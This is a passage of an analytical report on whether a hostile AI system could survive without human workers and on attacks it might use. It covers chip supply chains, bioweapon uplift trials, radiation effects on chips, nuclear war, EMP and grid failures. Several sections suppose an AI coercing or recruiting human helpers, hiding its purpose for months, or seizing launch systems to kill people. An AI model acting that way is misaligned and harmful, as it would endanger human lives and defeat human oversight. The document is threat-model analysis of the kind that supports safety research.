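Lee also doubts that companies will want so many humanoids. In a factory, it is often cheaper to bolt a simple machine to the floor, let it do 90% of the task, and pay a person to bring it boxes of parts. This kind of automation can make a company far more productive without ever removing its last workers. He would therefore take a rapid rise in humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, and rapid progress in specialised robots alone as a sign that people will remain essential. Cotra would count either kind of robot as progress, as long as automation keeps spreading through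 the supply chain.

### What the workers know

Even robots with perfect hands would need tacit knowledge, the skill that experienced workers have but haven't written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs.

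Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge before any disaster, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that AI systems may become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

TSMC's records give both of them some support. Between 2013 and 2025 its employees registered 656,387 trade secrets in an internal system. These secrets are written down rather than tacit, so an AI system with access to the archive would start with far more than textbooks. TSMC is also turning its engineers' experience into standard software procedures. On the other hand, hundreds of thousands of entries from one company suggest how much detail there is to know, and the company still needs its engineers. Learning by trial and error in a fab would also be slow, because a wafer takes months to finish, and risky,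 because a mistake could damage a machine that nobody could replace.

Whether companies will automate this work depends on what they would gain. Lee asked why removing people from a fab would be hugely profitable if it only saved their wages. On TaiwanPlus's figures, TSMC spends about $12 billion a year on pay and benefits, roughly a tenth of its 2025 revenue. Cotra has a much larger gain in mind, the extra fabs that companies could build if they didn't need to find and train so many specialists. Spending on components for AI chips by the four leading American designers rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that companies weren't building them because tacit knowledge is hard to pass on.

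The incentive to automate weakens further up the supply chain. A company may spend billions to automate a fab that is limiting its sales, but a mine or chemical plant that sells a little of its output to chipmakers has no comparable reason to replace its last few workers. Collier raised this problem, and Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would do these jobs without anyone having to automate each one separately. That might work, but her forecast then relies heavily on such robots becoming good and cheap within the decade.

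Lee has the stronger argument about timing if AI keeps using its present kind of hardware. A ten-year path would require capable robots, durable bodies, recorded know-how and automated upstream industries, all at about the same time. Success in one would help with the others, since better AI could design better robots. The uncertainty is still large. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself and concludes that full independence could take more than a century. But its difficulty ratings came from language models, so it is hardly an independent forecast.

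### Machines that grow

AI systems may be able to avoid most of the supply chain. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She imagines AI eventually running inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which would reproduce within hours using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.

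A bacterium makes its own working parts from simple nutrients, which shows that almost complete closure is possible without a fab or a mine. This doesn't show that anyone can make cells run an AI model, or build similarly self-sufficient equipment that does. Lee compares the problem to flight, where engineers have built aeroplanes that outperform birds in some respects but are nowhere near building a bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real one. He thinks sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution, though the new technology might take decades to develop. Cotra thinks it is hard to justify giving this route a very low probability. Much of their disagreement is about how fast systems far more intelligent than people could invent things, and the history of delivery robots provides little evidence about that.

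### How many people does AI need?

Self-sufficiency is a matter of degree. As a weaker milestone than complete self-sufficiency, Cotra proposes the number of people needed to sustain an AI population of a given size. That number should fall as automation spreads, so researchers could track it for years before it reached zero.

She guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people, but nobody has mapped the whole supply chain to check. TSMC and ASML, two of the best-known companies in it, together employ about 134,000 people, little more than 1% of ten million. The rest would be at their thousands of suppliers, and in power, transport, mining, construction and the industries that support those. It is also hard to decide whom to count, because a fab engineer needs food and a doctor, but an AI system doesn't need every farmer and doctor who serves the rest of the population.

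The kind of people matters as well as the number. Cotra describes a thousand people with no special training who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI system tells them. The AI supplies all the knowledge, and they do only the manual labor. Lee agrees that AI could direct human workers in this way a decade or more before robots can replace them, although he hopes people would refuse. But he thinks such a society would need tens of millions of workers rather than a thousand.

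Cotra then suggested that millions of robots might do nearly everything, with only thousands of people handling the exceptions. Lee still thought that was too few people, because the exceptions are spread all over the world. Somebody has to climb the telephone pole, crawl under the floor to connect a fibre, or be at the mine in Chile that supplies a resource. A robot that does 99% of a job reduces the hours people work there, but it may not remove the need for a person nearby.

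The number of people needed to replace AI hardware affects what an AI system could do after an attack. If it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, it might be able to coerce them or find willing helpers, as Cotra points out. It could not easily do that with tens of millions of people in dozens of countries, most of whom don't know that their work keeps an AI system running.

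## Biological attack and the loss of the workforce

A disease could remove those workers in dozens of countries without damaging any machines. Biological agents avoid direct damage to hardware more clearly than any other kind of attack, but they are the worst at preserving the people and services that the hardware needs. A pandemic can reach the crews of every power station, fab and data centre within months, whereas a bomb kills the workers at one site.

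Analysts also treat biology as the leading case because a disease spreads without further effort from the attacker. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that humanity's deadliest mass killings have mostly been incidental. For example, the diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed far more Indigenous people than their guns did. Successful deliberate attacks have been very rare because most people have no wish to kill strangers, and those who do have seldom had the expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will give them that expertise.

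A few groups have wanted destruction on that scale. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, reports that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. The cult tried to make a biological weapon, but its best-known attack, on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995, was chemical. That attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to the Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

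### Who would be left

Vermeer's team at RAND doubted that nuclear war could kill everyone but took pathogens more seriously. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that it could not determine whether pathogens present a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

Vermeer's figure of more than 800,000 survivors at 99.99% lethality assumes that everyone catches the disease. If *N* is the world's population, *r* the share of people the disease reaches and *d* the share of those who die, the number of survivors is

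*N* × (1 − *rd*).

With 8.2 billion people and the same lethality, about 9 million people would survive if one in a thousand avoided the disease, and about 83 million would survive if one in a hundred did. In both cases, nearly all the survivors would be people who never caught the disease.

Vermeer, in Scientific American, calls isolation the key limitation of a biological attack. He accepts that lethality could in principle come close to 100%, but he argues that communities would inevitably cut themselves off from a pandemic that threatened the whole species. An AI trying to cause human extinction would then have to reach those communities or kill them in some other way.

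Isolation has worked before. In 1918, American Samoa kept ships away and recorded no deaths from the influenza pandemic, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. ÓhÉigeartaigh says that pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. The epidemics in the Americas show that disease can help to destroy whole societies and still leave survivors. But those deaths came in many waves over about a century, alongside conquest and forced labour, so we can't infer from them what a single outbreak would do.

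ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible path from a natural pandemic to extinction. For engineered diseases, one pair of researchers called the probability of extinction "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at as much as 1 in 30 over the coming century. No data can settle the matter, because no past pandemic involved an engineered disease. Even a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, according to RAND.

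An AI system would have to take further action to find the isolated survivors after the first wave of deaths. By then, RAND argues, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". With today's technology, the AI system would therefore lose the machines it needed to finish the attack.

### Testing whether AI helps novices

Most of the public evidence on AI and biological weapons concerns the earlier question of whether AI models give unskilled people useful laboratory skills. The best test so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It split 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind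 and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together imitated the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and the assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it two and a half times.

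AI users did better on some easier measures. Among them, 68.8% succeeded in keeping cells alive, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

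The trial rules out a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices like these, but not a moderate one. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the actual rates were much lower, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old. However, the organisers supplied the laboratory and its materials and set separate tasks, some simplified, so even the successful participants did not show that they could run a whole project.

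A newer trial adds little evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes giving novices five hours to plan a laboratory project with either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Judges checked the plans against 14 criteria, but nobody tested them in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and had one significant outlier. Participants used only the model they were given, so the trial can show which model helps more, but not how much either improves on a search engine. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

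### Why high scores don't produce laboratory skill

The results on written tests look far more alarming. The non-profit SecureBio has a 322-question test on diagnosing and fixing problems in virology experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%.

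Novices with AI therefore did only about half as well as the best models alone. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models, but some probably comes from the novices, who have to ask the right question and recognise a good answer. AI has helped novices much more on other digital tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

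Laboratory work also requires skill with the hands and eyes, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users came to find AI less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

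The models' mistakes were also a barrier. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a notice in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would quickly give plausible but wrong answers. An expert might have noticed the errors. This suggests that uplift could grow as models make fewer mistakes, even if nobody finds a better way to teach manual skills.

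### The developers' thresholds

AI developers have to make decisions before such trials are finished, so they set thresholds and judge which ones a model may have crossed. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

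Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. The CB-1 judgement is partly a precaution, since Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold. Anthropic considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible with its safeguards in place. It had judged Claude Opus 5 the same way on both thresholds.

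The evidence on CB-2 comes largely from specialists who worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which meant that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found that it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. But they judged that most of the catastrophic scenarios experts developed with it were largely feasible.

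Anthropic ran an exercise in which five teams planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using LLMs. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The teams with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. So in planning, AI may already make up for much of the difference between a trained biologist and a specialist, even though it gave novices little help with lab work in 2025.

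The CB-2 judgement is becoming harder to make. In *Claude Fable 5*, its system card for an earlier pair of models, Anthropic called the decision "much less clear" than before. It also thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the latest decision depends heavily on evaluations run by people. These are slow to repeat and rely on the opinions of a few experts, but the automated tests have problems too. Anthropic doubts that one of them meaningfully predicts whether the designs it scores would work in practice.

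### An AI system without hands

None of this evidence measures an autonomous attack. In the laboratory trial, a person who had a laboratory and wanted to finish the work asked a model for help. An AI system acting for itself might know far more than a novice, but it would need a laboratory and someone or something to do the work there, and it would have to hide its purpose for months.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one, or made or released a pathogen. But AI systems can already direct legitimate experiments. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. People had built that laboratory, and it did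 a narrow range of work that its owners wanted done.

RAND researchers thought that an AI system would need either human help or generally capable robots. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that they overemphasized the robots, because an AI could hire or persuade people. This is a fair objection, and it limits what we can learn from the laboratory trial. If an AI system recruited experienced people, the failures of untrained students would not help us estimate its chances of success. The trial is somewhat more informative about an AI that had to rely on untrained people, but the participants chose what to ask, whereas an AI in charge would give the orders.

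The weaknesses that Anthropic's reviewers found may matter more. An expert who uses AI can correct an error in its plan, but an AI system working with people who didn't understand the project would have to find the error itself. Anthropic observed that users without the knowledge to challenge the model's mistakes tended to carry them forward. This weakness of current models is not a permanent barrier. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a team at RAND is already studying how AI agents could lower the expertise that biological work requires.

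### How many workers a power grid can lose

In a severe pandemic, whoever caused it, keeping AI hardware running would depend on how many people could still get to work. COVID-19 provides some evidence, but only about relatively mild pandemics. It probably killed about 15 million people in its first two years, or 0.2% of the world's population, most of them past working age.

During COVID-19, absence was a bigger problem than death. Sickness absence in England's National Health Service rose from about 4% in a normal April to about 6% in April 2020. On the worst days of that month, nearly a fifth of New York City's uniformed police were off sick. Both services were under great strain but kept working. Before COVID-19, US government planners assumed that absence might reach 40% at the peak of a severe pandemic, including people who stayed home to care for relatives or out of fear.

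During the COVID-19 pandemic, electricity companies worried most about their control rooms, where a small number of qualified operators do work that others can't quickly learn. In the spring of 2020, New York's grid operator housed about three dozen staff at its two control centres for several weeks. Other companies kept crews apart so that one infection could not spread to every shift, and postponed maintenance that would have brought in outside contractors. The pandemic caused no widespread blackouts.

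This suggests that a grid can cope with 20% of its workers being absent for a few weeks, and perhaps 40% if it has prepared. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when workers die. A sick operator usually returns within a fortnight, but a replacement for a dead one may need years of training. Housing crews at work also protects only the crews, who still depend on people living outside for food, fuel, spare parts and repairs to power lines. If a disease killed a large share of those it infected, some operators would refuse to leave their families.

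If a pandemic killed half of a grid's workers and half of its customers, the remaining staff would have far fewer homes and businesses to supply. They could close the plants that need the most labour and gather the surviving operators at the rest. But a large grid couldn't shrink in proportion to demand, because it needs about the same number of lines and substations to connect its plants to its customers however little electricity they use. No pandemic has tested how a modern grid copes with such losses, but a reasonable guess is that permanently losing a tenth of the workforce would leave most grids running, while losing half would break many of them into smaller, isolated grids with frequent blackouts.

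If 90% of the workforce died, the survivors might keep a few plants going, most easily hydroelectric ones, but they would want the electricity for water, food and medicine, and data centres would need it too. Researchers cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh describe a "wildfire" pandemic in which food, water, power and policing all break down. Each failure would make the others worse, since operators who can't get food or safe water will stop coming to work.

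The isolated communities that would prevent extinction could therefore help keep the machines running if some of them were power station crews. An attack that also killed those crews would leave nobody to run the stations.

### Chip production would stop first

Chip production would probably stop after a smaller loss of workers than electricity supply would, because it relies on many specialised teams, some with no substitute. Suppose that each essential team has ten members and needs at least six of them to work. If each person's availability is independent of the others', these are the odds that one team can work and that a chain needing 20 such teams can work.

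| Share of workers available | Chance that one team can work | Chance that all 20 can work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99.8% | 97% |
| 80% | 97% | 51% |
| 70% | 85% | 4% |
| 60% | 63% | 0.01% |

The team sizes are invented, but the pattern would hold for other numbers. A loss that any single site could easily absorb can stop a long chain. Real companies could reduce the disruption by using up stocks or lending each other staff. But people in one workshop tend to fall ill together, which would make it more likely that a whole team was missing at once.

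COVID-19 caused a small version of this problem in two industries, where the number of people ill nationwide mattered less than where they worked. The big fabs in Taiwan mostly kept running, but in 2021 outbreaks and restrictions slowed factories in Malaysia that package and test chips, and carmakers on other continents had to cut production for lack of parts. A year earlier, outbreaks at a few very large American meat plants had briefly removed about 40% of the country's capacity to slaughter pigs.

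A halt in chip production would affect AI systems slowly. At the 9% annual failure rate used earlier, a data centre would lose about 17% of its chips after two years without replacements. If workers had only been absent, production could resume within months, well before the shortage became serious. If nearly all the specialists had died, Lee estimates that restarting the fabs could take decades. Most of the existing chips would have worn out by then, even where the power had stayed on.

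## Radiation and nuclear weapons

Radiation, unlike disease, can damage computers as well as people. It takes much less radiation to kill a person than to ruin a chip, so in principle an attack could kill a data centre's staff and leave its chips working. But the only weapons that could irradiate people on a large scale also produce blast, fire and electrical surges, which destroy hardware and power grids.

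### How radiation harms people and chips

Ionising radiation consists of particles or rays with enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. The unit of dose is the gray, which is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of material. A dose of about 4 gray to the whole body over a short time kills roughly half of people who get no medical treatment, yet it carries only enough energy to warm the body by about a thousandth of a degree Celsius.

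Such a small dose can kill because it damages DNA. Radiation breaks the strands directly and also splits water molecules into reactive fragments that damage them. Cells repair most of the breaks, but a badly damaged cell often dies when it next starts to divide. The harm therefore appears first in tissues whose cells divide constantly, such as the lining of the gut and the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. After about 4 gray, a person may be sick for a day or two, seem to recover, and then die weeks later of infection or bleeding as their blood cells run out.

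A chip doesn't have to grow new cells to keep working. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes two ways radiation harms it. In the first, electric charge slowly builds up in the chip's insulating layers until its transistors no longer switch properly. In the second, a single particle leaves a trail of charge that changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. This error usually does no lasting harm to the chip, since writing new data over the old removes it, but the calculation in progress may give a wrong answer.

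Radiation-resistant chips exist, but they cost more, run more slowly and are several generations behind the best ordinary chips, so AI data centres use ordinary ones.

### Google's test

The best measurements for AI chips come from Project Suncatcher, Google's research into putting data centres in orbit. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) describe testing one of Google's AI chips and its host server in a proton beam at a Californian laboratory. The chip ran memory tests, calculations and a working AI model during the exposure. The team estimates that a shielded chip in orbit would absorb about 1.5 gray a year, or 7.5 gray over a five-year mission. That is nearly twice the dose that would kill half the people who received it all at once.

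The memory stacks beside the processor were the most sensitive to accumulated damage, and their tests began to show irregularities at 20 gray. The other tests kept running correctly up to 150 gray, the highest dose the team gave a single chip, and accumulated damage caused no permanent failure. Dividing the two doses by 4 gray gives a margin of about 5 to 37 times. The chip might have survived more than 150 gray, since testing stopped there, but other chips might be less resistant.

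The comparison is also approximate because Google measured the dose from protons in silicon, whereas the figure for people applies mainly to gamma rays in tissue. Neutrons harm tissue more than gamma rays do at the same dose.

Machines that survive the radiation may still malfunction during it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also measured how often momentary errors occurred, and the measured rates imply the following numbers for a dose of 4 gray.

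| Type of error | Average dose per error | Expected number in 4 gray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong result with no warning | 0.17 gray | 24 |
| Memory error that the chip cannot correct | 0.44 gray | 9 |
| Server crash starting in its main memory | 4 gray | 1 |
| Server crash starting in its processor | 4.5 gray | 0.9 |

If a server with eight of these chips received the 4 gray over a day, it would have about 73 uncorrectable memory errors, or one every 20 minutes. Software could restart the job after each error, so the server could still run a trained model, though slowly and with some wrong answers. Training a new model would be hopeless, because a cluster of 16,384 chips, the size Meta used for Llama 3, would have nearly two such errors every second.

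Fallout would cause far fewer of these errors than the proton beam did. Its main danger at a distance comes from gamma rays, which add to the slow damage but rarely change individual bits, although neutrons from a nuclear explosion do change them.

An AI chip also depends on many other parts that may be less robust. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes nine episodes of lost service and silent errors in a test of a much smaller AI system. All nine began under a wide beam that covered the memory and other circuits on the board as well as the main chip, and none under a narrower beam centred on the chip. This small sample suggests that the rest of the board can fail first. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) adds that radiation can corrupt the operating system, the stored data and the software that assigns work to chips. Designers can reduce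 the risk by correcting memory errors, saving progress often, and running important calculations more than once.

### Blast and fire

A nuclear explosion releases only a small part of its energy as immediate radiation. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the pressure wave crushes buildings and the wind behind it tears them apart, while heat from the fireball burns people and starts fires that can merge into a firestorm. The blast from the large weapons that make up most of the major arsenals would wreck ordinary buildings well beyond the distance at which the immediate radiation would kill someone.

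A chip that could absorb 150 gray would not survive the collapse of the building around it, and an intact chip would be useless if the blast had destroyed its cooling plant or power lines. Chips' higher tolerance for radiation matters only where the radiation is lethal to people and the other effects are mild. In a nuclear war, those places are mostly downwind of an explosion.

### The neutron bomb

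The neutron bomb seemed to be an exception. It became famous in the late 1970s as a nuclear weapon that would kill people and leave buildings standing, and Soviet propagandists attacked it as the weapon of capitalists who valued property above lives.

American planners wanted the neutron bomb for a narrower purpose, to stop columns of Soviet tanks in Europe. Armour protects a tank's crew considerably from blast and heat, but neutrons pass through it fairly easily. A weapon that released more of its energy as neutrons could therefore disable the crews with less damage to nearby towns than an ordinary nuclear weapon used to stop the same tanks.

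A neutron bomb is still a nuclear weapon, and its blast and heat would destroy ordinary buildings near the explosion. Neutrons also make some ordinary materials radioactive. Because air absorbs neutrons, the extra radiation reaches only a fairly small area. Willis and colleagues say that nuclear powers adopted these weapons only for niche uses.

The neutron bomb would also have endangered electronics near its victims. A dose of 4 gray takes weeks to kill, but planners wanted tank crews to stop fighting within minutes. That requires a far higher dose, well above the 20 gray at which Google's memory tests began to show irregularities. The neutron bomb was the closest weapons designers came to an attack that kills people and spares machines, but it would have done this imperfectly and over only a small part of a battlefield.

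### Contamination

Fallout can spread much further than blast. According to Willis and colleagues, fallout from a single large weapon can kill unsheltered people across many thousands of square miles. Many of the buildings there would be undamaged, so chips in these areas would be the most likely to outlast the people who maintain them.

If the radiation inside a data centre stayed at 0.05 gray a day, a technician would reach the American annual limit for radiation workers in a day. That limit is 50 millisieverts, which for gamma rays equals about 0.05 gray. The chips would take 400 days to absorb 20 gray and more than eight years to absorb 150. They could probably tolerate the radiation for years, but each ordinary repair would expose somebody to it.

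Real fallout weakens quickly at first. By a civil defence rule of thumb, the radiation drops to about a tenth each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold. It would be a tenth as strong after seven hours as after one, a hundredth as strong after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. Crews could therefore return to many sites within days or weeks, although some contamination can remain for decades.

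The timing is bad for the hardware, however, because the radiation would be strongest in the first few days, when the power stations most needed operators and the backup generators needed fuel deliveries. By the time it was safe to go back, many sites would have lost power.

The 1986 accident at Chernobyl gives some idea of how well people and machines cope with contamination. Several of the remote-controlled machines sent to clear radioactive debris from the roof broke down, some because radiation had ruined their electronics. Soldiers then shovelled much of the debris off by hand. They could do work the machines had failed to do because each soldier worked for only a minute or two and was replaced before receiving a lethal dose.

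The power station's other three reactors later went back into service, and the last ran until 2000. Contamination therefore doesn't always drive a workforce away permanently. But the Soviet Union sent hundreds of thousands of people to clean up and built a new town for the station's workers. A country that had just fought a nuclear war probably could not do the same.

Radiological devices spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Analysts generally expect them to disrupt more than they kill, because the material is diluted as it spreads and people can leave the area. The same was true of a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, where people opened an abandoned medical radiation source. Four died, and the authorities had to screen more than 110,000 people for contamination.

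A radiological attack could force a data centre to close without damaging its chips, but copies of the same AI system could run elsewhere. An attacker would have to contaminate an enormous number of sites to remove the global workforce that AI hardware depends on, and most workers would survive by moving away.

### The whole arsenal

A full nuclear war could kill on a much larger scale, but RAND researchers doubt that it would kill everyone. Vermeer argues in Scientific American that even if an AI system launched all of the world's warheads, which number more than 12,000, the combined explosions, fallout and climate effects would most likely not cause human extinction. People are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there are not enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

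The earlier RAND assessment by Willis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about fallout. The best available evidence suggests that causing extinction through contamination would take an arsenal many times larger than any during the Cold War. The combined total peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh.

For people far from the explosions, nuclear winter is a greater danger. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Willis and colleagues consider a war in which many weapons hit every city of at least 10 million people. In a worst-case estimate, less than 165 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. The asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs put 750 million to 2.5 billion tonnes there, at least 4.5 times as much.

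Scientists disagree about how much smoke a nuclear war would produce and how high it would rise. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, but a rival team expects less soot and milder effects. Even under the higher estimate, about 3 billion people would survive. Willis and colleagues add that a future arsenal built and used to kill everyone might be able to do so, but they consider it unlikely that anyone will create one.

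A nuclear war could destroy AI's supply chain well before it threatened human survival. Willis and colleagues expect that the targeted countries could lose the factories and infrastructure that support a modern economy. A war between major powers could easily involve several of the countries that make most of the world's chips. Data centres far from the fighting might survive, but their operators probably could not replace chips that failed.

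An AI system would also need a way to start the war. Vermeer's team assumed for the sake of argument that it could gain control of the launch systems. Willis and colleagues think AI is much more likely to contribute to a war through error. For example, a system that advises military commanders might wrongly report an incoming attack, and a person might then order retaliation. A small group of terrorists misusing AI could cause a war of this size only by provoking a nuclear state, because their own arsenal would be too small.

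### Electromagnetic pulse

An EMP does the opposite of what the neutron bomb was supposed to do. Willis and colleagues say it poses little direct risk to living things but can severely damage technology and infrastructure. A nuclear explosion high above the ground can produce an EMP over a very large area.

Horton (2019) describes three phases of the pulse in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*. The first rises within billionths of a second and can damage electronics. The second resembles a nearby lightning strike and probably would not harm transmission lines. The third, which resembles the effect of a severe solar storm, is much weaker but can last for minutes. It can damage transformers or cause the grid's voltage to collapse.

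The slow phase is dangerous to power grids because their lines are so long. A field of 20 volts per kilometre would create up to 2,000 volts between the ends of a 100-kilometre line, but only about 0.0002 volts across a chip one centimetre wide. The voltage drives currents through transformers not built to carry them, so the transformers overheat and draw extra power from the grid. The fast phase is a bigger threat to data centres because ordinary cables can pick it up and carry a surge into the equipment.

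Analysts agree that an EMP could damage a power grid but disagree about how badly. Congress set up the EMP Commission in 2001 to study the danger to the United States. In *Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2017), the commission described a "present and continuing existential threat" to critical infrastructure from a combination of EMP, cyberattacks and solar storms. It feared blackouts of a year or longer that could kill a large fraction of Americans, according to the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns 'blackout' of electricity, food, water*.

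The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation funded by the electricity industry, reached a less alarming conclusion (EPRI, 2019). It spent three years testing equipment in laboratories and modelling the American transmission system, using scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory. EPRI found that an EMP could black out a region but did not find that it would cause a nationwide blackout lasting months or years. It also expected very little damage to large transformers, which can take a long time to replace.

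According to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, EPRI found that recovery would take about as long as after other large outages only if power companies had installed protection against the fast phase, including shielded control cables and surge protectors. George Baker, an engineer who favours stronger protection, said that companies were reluctant to install it because no regulations required them to. EPRI was also unsure how damaged relays, the devices that disconnect faulty lines, would behave in a real event, or how damage to power station controls would affect the grid later.

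The study covered only the transmission system. In the EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Randy Horton, an EPRI technical expert, cautioned that a pulse "would hit everything" and that EPRI had not solved the whole problem. The Commission was concerned with all critical infrastructure, including communications and the supply of food and water. Their findings therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the transmission lines could survive while power stations or telephone networks failed.

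Critics also challenged EPRI's analysis of the grid itself. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) presents counterpoints from a review that began at a meeting of nearly 200 military, government, academic and industry experts. There is little field evidence to settle the argument. An American nuclear test over the Pacific in 1962 put out 36 strings of streetlights and set off burglar alarms as far away as Hawaii. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan around the same time reportedly damaged communications and power supplies. These tests show that the effect is real, but grids and electronics have changed greatly since then.

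EPRI has the better evidence on transmission lines and transformers, because it tested equipment and modelled the grid in detail. Its findings are much less reassuring about power stations and data centres, which that study did not examine. But an AI system would gain little from an EMP attack whichever side is right. If the damage were limited, most people would survive and the grid would be restored. If it were as bad as the Commission feared, the grid and many electronic systems would fail first, and people would die later as a result.

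Recent research on solar storms is relevant to the slow phase of EMP. Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (2026) describes a study, published in September 2026, that found widespread potential for grid failure on the American East Coast during a storm of a strength expected about once every 250 years. This suggests that some regional grids remain vulnerable to slow currents. But a solar storm has no equivalent of the fast phase, so we can't infer from the study how well a data centre's electronics would survive an EMP.

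## Attacks on power, water and communications

Hackers can cut off a city's electricity without using an EMP or burning out any transformers. Such an attack would leave the chips undamaged, but it would threaten an AI system more directly than most attacks on people, because data centres share their power, water and communications with the people it would harm.

### How the services depend on each other

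Gas-fired power stations need gas from pipelines, and the gas industry needs electricity for its wells, processing plants and some of its compressors. A shortage of either can therefore cause a shortage of the other. In February 2021, when extreme cold had already reduced gas supplies in Texas, the grid operator cut power to some customers to save the rest of the grid. Some of those cuts hit gas facilities, which then delivered even less fuel to the power stations. More than 4 million homes and businesses lost power, many of them for days.

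Iran had a similar fuel problem in November 2026. According to The Times of Israel's *Iranian president working in the dark as country introduces rolling power cuts*, the country was already short of energy when American and Israeli strikes damaged its gas infrastructure. The national electricity company then announced power cuts of about two hours every two days.

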